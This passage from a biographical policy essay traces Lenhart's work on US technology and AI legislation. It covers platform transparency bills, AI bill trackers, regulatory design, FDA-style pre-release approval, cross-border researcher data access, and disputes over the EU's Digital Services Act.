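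Parts of DSOSA look safer than others. The number of posts a platform removed and the price of an advertisement are facts, but whether its service damages civic discourse is a matter of judgement, and a duty to report on that is closer to what the Ninth Circuit rejected. Lenhart acknowledged that researcher access had to be balanced against the First Amendment. Her general answer was that process rules don't tell companies to remove more or less. That is a good reply to the charge of censorship but only a partial reply to the argument about compelled speech, which applies even if the government never asks a platform to remove a post.

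### Why technology bills stall

Lenhart left Trahan's office in early 2023 with neither bill enacted. She gave Hendrix several reasons why Congress passes so few technology laws.

- **Few constituents call about it.** People ask their representatives about prices and healthcare. She thought technology lay underneath many of these concerns, and pointed out that 17 environmental groups had endorsed DSOSA because they believed online advertising and misinformation were holding back climate laws. Most voters don't make that connection.
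- **It needs 60 votes in the Senate.** Democrats passed their 2022 climate law with a simple majority because a special budget procedure covers taxes and spending. New rules for companies don't qualify. Congress could give the FTC money to hire technologists, but not new laws to enforce.
- **The text has to be ready when a scandal strikes.** When the public learned in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of Facebook users' data, Congress had no well-developed privacy bill. When Facebook's internal research came out in 2021, nobody had yet written DSOSA.

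She added that party leaders and the White House have to agree on a particular bill, and that agreement on broad aims such as privacy tends to break down over the details. She didn't know how much the companies' money mattered.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, fits most of this account. It bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Parents could easily understand the problem, and teenage victims campaigned for the bill. Its sponsors had the text ready before the First Lady, Melania Trump, took up the cause. The Senate passed it without objection, so the 60-vote threshold didn't matter, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

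But the law also succeeded by avoiding what made DSOSA difficult. It covers one kind of image and creates no new bureau, "all without amending Section 230", as its lead sponsor, Ted Cruz, said in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*. It also specifies what platforms must take down, the approach Lenhart was trying to move Congress away from, and the short deadline gives them a reason to delete content before checking it.

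Child safety is a harder test. By 2026 it was an issue for voters, and both Senate candidates in Texas criticized social media's effects on children. The Kids Online Safety Act, which dates from 2022, originally included risk assessments, outside audits and researcher access like DSOSA's, but only for harms to minors. A Senate committee unanimously approved the current version in August 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The House had already passed its own package by 267 to 117 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Kids’ safety package wins House approval*).

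The two chambers had still not agreed by October. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) says the largest gap was over the Senate bill's "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent certain harms to minors. Senator Rand Paul also blocked an attempt to pass that bill without a recorded vote. Public concern and finished text were therefore not enough to secure agreement. Of Lenhart's explanations, the collapse over details fits best here, because the chambers disagreed about how much responsibility platforms should bear for harm.

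DSOSA never received a vote and expired with the 117th Congress in January 2023. Trahan does not appear to have reintroduced it. In December 2025, her office was still asking Congress to let researchers inspect platforms, in that case for violations of child protections. She supported the House's child safety package in June 2026.

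## The George Washington University fellowship and the tracking of AI bills, from 2023

Lenhart, who had already worked in congressional offices, became a policy fellow at IDDP on 1 March 2023, when Rebekah Tromble was its director. Policy fellows there connect researchers with lawmakers. In 2026, IDDP advertised for a policy fellow who could turn academic findings into short briefings and build relationships with congressional offices.

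She signed a June 2023 report as Knight Policy Fellow, a title named after the foundation that supports IDDP, and the institute's staff page listed her for a time as "Specialized Faculty". Both titles appear to refer to the same job. She was also a nonresident scholar in the Carnegie Endowment's technology programme, probably in 2023 or 2024, since Carnegie's biography of her mentions her work in the House but not the White House.

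According to The Org, a business directory, she went on assignment in 2024 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. The re:publica conference, where she spoke in 2025, listed her as a senior adviser to the principal deputy director for policy, who was apparently also the acting head of OSTP's science and society division. None of her biographies describes her work there. She was back by April 2025, when she spoke as an IDDP fellow at Public Knowledge's *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap*, a panel on designing a new regulator.

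Tromble left that year, and Bailard and Porter introduced themselves as her successors in *Message from the IDDP Directors* (2025). Lenhart's fellowship seems to have ended in spring or early summer 2026. She still used the title of policy fellow in *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026), a bibliography from March. The university opened a search for a policy fellow on 30 March, though the advertisement doesn't name her and IDDP has had more than one fellow. By April the Knight First Amendment Institute was calling her an independent scholar, and by July IDDP's website called her a former fellow. Pages that still list the fellowship, such as Just Security's contributor page, are out of date.

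### The bill tracker

In *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*, Lenhart (2024) recalled that the mood changed quickly in February 2023, when the New York Times put a columnist's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot on its front page. Within weeks, journalists were reporting that Congress had fallen behind on AI. One Times article suggested that Congress had not even proposed a law to protect people from AI.

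Lenhart knew of dozens of relevant bills. On 12 April she circulated a list as an online document, and current and former congressional staff added to it. In June she published *Federal AI Legislation*, which analyses about 30 bills from the 117th Congress. Her argument was that a chatbot or image generator is a system for processing data, and members had already written many bills about processing data. She sorted them into five categories:

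- **New agencies** with technical staff and the power to write rules
- **Risk assessment and transparency**, including DSOSA and a bill requiring companies to assess software that influences decisions about jobs, housing or healthcare
- **Data protection**, including the bipartisan American Data Privacy and Protection Act
- **Product design**, such as limits on interfaces that manipulate people or keep children online
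- **Competition**, including two bills that grew out of the House antitrust investigation

For the last category, Lenhart drew on what she had learned about cloud computing in 2020. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers while building or investing in rival AI tools. She concluded that one of the competition bills would probably have required them to separate their cloud businesses from the rest of their companies.

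She left out state and foreign laws, as well as copyright, computer chips, media literacy, financial services, the workforce and national security. These are large omissions, since copyright and jobs are two of the main disputes about AI. None of the bills had become law, so no court had interpreted them, and she presented her readings as her best understanding of what their sponsors intended. She was right that Congress had made proposals, but a reader worried about chatbots in 2023 could fairly reply that bills offer no protection if they never get a vote.

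### Does the bill cover a chatbot?

Most of the work concerned the bills' definitions. A bill's duties apply only to the companies it defines as covered, and most sponsors had been thinking about social media. But a company might, for example, offer a homework chatbot that many 15-year-olds use and that sometimes gives them dangerous advice about dieting.

The 2022 version of the Kids Online Safety Act covered several kinds of platform, including any online platform that "connects to the internet" and that minors are likely to use. Lenhart thought this would cover most generative AI tools. The homework company would have had to take reasonable measures to prevent eating disorders and offer parental controls.

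DSOSA is harder to apply because it covers "interactive computer services", a term from Section 230, and courts had not settled whether a chatbot is one. If it is, the homework company could have faced many of the bill's duties, depending on its size. If it isn't, the bill would have affected chatbots only indirectly. A large social network would have had to consider the harm from AI-made posts spreading on its service, but the homework company would have had no duties under the bill.

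In July 2023 the Senate Commerce Committee narrowed the simpler definition by removing the words about connecting to the internet and limiting the category to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content. Lenhart (2023), in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, concluded that the child safety bill probably no longer covered chatbots, which would exclude the homework company.

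A broad definition can extend duties written for social media to chatbots, where many of them make little sense. A chatbot has no users' posts to remove, for example, so it can't usefully report how many it removed. In *Roundup of Federal Legislative Proposals that Pertain to Generative AI*, Lenhart (2023) suggested that Congress could write broad requirements and let an agency such as the FTC fit them to each kind of service. She added that this would need a Supreme Court friendlier to agencies than it was then. Her concern was justified, because in June 2024 the Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. Congress now has more reason to settle such questions in the text of its laws.

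### Old bills or a new process

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, believed that generative AI was too new for this approach. By Lenhart's account, he thought senators needed a more "innovative" way of consulting experts than public hearings. In 2023 he published a framework of principles and planned a series of meetings meant to lead to legislation.

Lenhart's own research partly supports him. She found that none of the bills from the previous Congress had specific rules on disclosing training data or on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The bills on researcher access were all about social media. There was also a case for writing legislation that clearly covered chatbots if nobody could say whether DSOSA did.

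She answered that Congress was not "starting from scratch" and complained that Schumer's framework referred to no concrete policies. Her more practical concern was that lawmakers were drawn to what she called "the allure of newness", while advocates spent 2023 explaining how existing privacy and competition bills would help with AI. In July 2024, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak wrote in AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* that Congress had lost months to deliberation centred on industry and was still sharply divided.

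Lenhart has the better argument on privacy and market power, where members had already negotiated detailed bill text. They had not done so on testing powerful general-purpose models, and Schumer has the better argument there. His process is not solely to blame for the lack of new laws, because Congress had failed to pass the older bills even before chatbots drew attention away from them.

Lenhart started a second list for the 118th Congress in August 2023 and noticed that lawmakers had begun to divide AI's dangers into "near-term" and "existential" risks. The near-term risks covered most of the subjects of the earlier bills, such as discrimination, privacy and misleading content. Existential risks included a future AI that escapes human control. She called these more speculative, but thought it reasonable for Congress to set up councils and order studies to prepare for them, provided it didn't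 ask understaffed agencies to repeat work they had already done. Some lawmakers also proposed "bright lines", or outright bans, including a ban on letting an autonomous system launch nuclear weapons.

The two groups overlap. One bill would have required health officials to assess whether AI could help someone develop a new pathogen. Whether that danger is near or speculative depends on how capable the models are, which the officials would have been trying to find out.

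### A hub and spokes

By January 2024 Lenhart was describing a way to divide the work of regulation, in which an AI system needs checking both as technology and in the place where people use it. Software that supposedly reads emotions from faces, for example, might have the same technical flaws in a school as in a car. But a teacher wrongly marking a child as inattentive causes a different kind of harm from a car failing to detect a sleepy driver.

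She described a "hub-and-spoke" model in which a central agency would handle matters common to all these uses, such as testing, disclosure and auditor certification. The Education Department would make rules for schools and the Transportation Department for cars. The hub could be a large new agency or something much smaller. One bill would have created a 25-person technology bureau inside the FTC, and another would have had the Commerce Department oversee companies that certified their own "critical-impact" systems.

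Republican staff on the Senate's health and education committee had objected in September 2023 that "a sweeping, one-size-fits-all approach" would not work and would stifle innovation. They had a point about uniform rules, since a six-month delay for safety checks may be sensible for software that prescribes drugs but absurd for software that schedules school buses. A central regulator might also overrule specialist agencies, which know their industries, without understanding their reasons.

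Lenhart's model withstands the objection because it leaves most of the rules about particular uses to those agencies. The objection is weaker for general-purpose systems. The same chatbot may give medical advice and mark essays, and without a hub each agency would have to work out for itself how the underlying model was trained and tested. The harder problem is who decides when the hub and a spoke disagree. Lenhart raised this in her June 2023 report when she asked how a new agency would affect the powers of existing ones, but she left the answer to lawmakers.

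She also argued that either arrangement would depend on technical standards, and that NIST, which writes them, needed more money. An auditor can't judge whether a company tested its software properly until someone has defined a proper test.

### Approval before release

In the same article Lenhart said she would look out for bills requiring approval before an AI system goes on sale, an idea "currently missing from the dialogue in Congress". This slightly overstated the gap, because her own list already included a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to license sophisticated general-purpose models, and a bill by Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham to license dominant platforms. But the Blumenthal-Hawley plan was an outline without legislative text, and the Warren-Graham bill would have licensed companies rather than approved each product.

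She was studying the idea herself as a visiting fellow at AI Now, a research institute, in late 2023 and early 2024. After AI Now brought together specialists in drug regulation and AI, she and West wrote its report on what AI regulators could learn from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They took no position on whether to create a new agency.

A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the FDA has reviewed evidence that it is safe and effective. Lenhart and West thought this control over entry to the market was the source of the FDA's power, because companies comply when they can't earn anything otherwise. This control also makes companies produce research they might not pay for voluntarily, much of which the FDA then publishes. The FDA is noticeably weaker once a drug is on sale, when the agency has to rely on monitoring and recalls.

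They found that the method would transfer best to specific uses of AI. If a company sells software for reading chest scans, a regulator can compare the software's diagnoses with those of doctors. The general-purpose model underneath might also write code or give legal advice, and nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. For models like that, they suggested looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole banking system.

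AI Now Institute's *Do we need an FDA for AI* describes sceptics' fear that approval would become box-ticking. Others, including Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, warn that it would cause technological stagnation. A start-up may run out of money during two years of tests that a large company can afford, and West and Kak conceded that the FDA's hurdles have hindered competition. This is awkward for Lenhart, who spent 2020 investigating companies that were already too powerful. Approval still looks worthwhile for products like the scan-reading software, where a mistake can kill someone and a test is feasible. For general-purpose models, the case for approval depends on whether they could do serious damage before anyone could withdraw them.

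Congress and the White House have since taken up the idea. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 was formally weaker, with a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

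The 2026 arrangement gives officials some of the FDA's power over market entry without its openness. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Lenhart and West had valued the FDA largely for the information it produces, so the arrangement lacks one of the parts they most wanted to copy.

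Lenhart meanwhile kept working on a permanent regulator. IDDP's *Calling All Recent Civil Servants* (2025) invited former officials to two workshops in May and June on how such an agency should run. IDDP's *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (2025) explains that the institute invited them because people who have worked in government know things about making rules that scholars don't. In February 2026, IDDP and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator held a day-long summit for people who had proposed similar agencies. Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) counted more than 20 papers, books, bills and other works on the idea, and set out a research agenda after the summit.

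These meetings were better suited to designing an agency than to deciding whether the country should have one. The organisers asked the former officials to imagine that the United States had already decided to create one, and many of the summit's guests had written the proposals under discussion.

### Research across borders

Lenhart's other main subject was how researchers could study platforms that operate worldwide. People were already discussing an international centre for this work while she was in Trahan's office. In 2022 the House's version of the annual defence bill included a provision directing the State Department to begin talks with allies about one. R Street's *The most important actions Congress can take on tech* called the proposal a "CERN for the internet", after the European physics laboratory, and urged the Senate to accept it because the Senate's version had nothing similar.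 It isn't clear whether Lenhart helped to write the provision. In May 2023 Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, were still asking the Biden administration to start such talks.

In *A Vision for Regulatory Harmonization to Spur International Research*, Lenhart (2023) explained why national laws wouldn't be enough. DSOSA relied on the FTC, which protects American consumers and presumably couldn't order a platform to hand over Ukrainians' data, so the bill would be little help to a researcher studying Russian propaganda in Ukraine. Even a single post can involve friends in several countries, which makes it hard to say which country's researchers should see it.

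She wanted governments to agree on shared rules in four areas:

- **Privacy.** American research rules generally allow scholars to use public posts freely, while European law protects personal data even after someone has made it public.
- **Ethics.** European reviewers tend to start from the rights of the people studied. American reviewers more often weigh the risks against the expected benefits.
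- **Competition.** Researchers need to combine data from several platforms, but the companies must not use the same arrangement to collude or spy on each other.
- **Illegal material.** People who study moderation may need to see what a platform removed, and countries differ on what it is a crime to possess.

This is harder than the comparison with CERN suggests. The data concern people with privacy rights, and whereas governments paid for the collider, private companies hold the data and may not want anyone to study them. Lenhart recognised that officials could misuse the data and thought the rules should generally keep law enforcement out. She returned to the ethics of this research in 2025. According to IDDP (2025), she and Brandon Silverman analysed interviews with 18 high-profile figures and drew up ethical advice for people who study social media.

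In the meantime, many American researchers hoped for help from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires large platforms to share data with approved researchers. Companies often apply a European rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. In *Platform Researcher Access Tools & The Brussels Effect*, Lenhart (2023) doubted that this pattern would extend to researchers' access to data. A platform can open a data tool to researchers in Europe without changing the product that everyone else uses, so it saves little by offering the tool to Americans.

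Lenhart responded with another tracker, which listed the tools that platforms released and where people could use them. The tracker doesn't compel companies to share data, but if a company said that sharing some kind of data was technically too difficult, American researchers could use the tracker to show that it was already doing so in Europe.

### Standards in place of Congress

By April 2025 Lenhart was looking for ways to bypass Congress. *Leveraging International Standards to Protect U.S. Consumers Online, No Congress Required* (Lenhart, 2025) proposed that American states refer in their laws to international standards that European law had helped to shape. Standards bodies would keep the technical requirements up to date, so each state wouldn't need a large agency of its own. Consumer groups could focus on a few standards instead of following more than 50 separate state processes.

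State laws in other fields already refer to outside standards. Many states require government websites to follow an international standard on access for disabled people. Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies using high-risk systems to consider NIST's risk framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. Most of the standards needed for platform transparency didn't exist yet, and Lenhart wanted civil society groups to help write them.

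She also proposed a way around the First Amendment problem that had troubled state disclosure laws. A state could require only a narrow report that courts would accept, and treat any company that met a fuller international standard as having complied. A platform that already prepared the fuller report for Europe could then send it to Colorado, but one that disliked disclosure could send the narrow report, and the attorney general could not demand more.

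Lenhart admitted in Just Security, which published the plan, that companies have too much influence over standards bodies and that copyright restricts many of their documents. She also noted that traditional bodies tend to avoid questions about values. These are serious weaknesses given her own history. In Ann Arbor she had complained about experts framing the debate over driverless cars, and a standards committee is further from most citizens than a state legislature. The plan makes most sense for technical matters, such as the format of an advertising library, and is a poor way to decide what counts as harm to civic discourse.

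The American government has since become openly hostile to the DSA. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the State Department had told diplomats in Europe to lobby against it. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million under the law, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Later that month the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship. They included Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued in 2023 over its use of the platform's data.

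The officials' best argument rests on the Brussels Effect. If a platform changes its worldwide moderation rules to satisfy European regulators, Americans may lose access to posts that the US Constitution protects. That is a reasonable concern about the DSA's duties to reduce risks, which can affect what a platform removes or promotes. It is a much weaker objection to researcher access, because letting researchers study posts doesn't require a platform to remove any.
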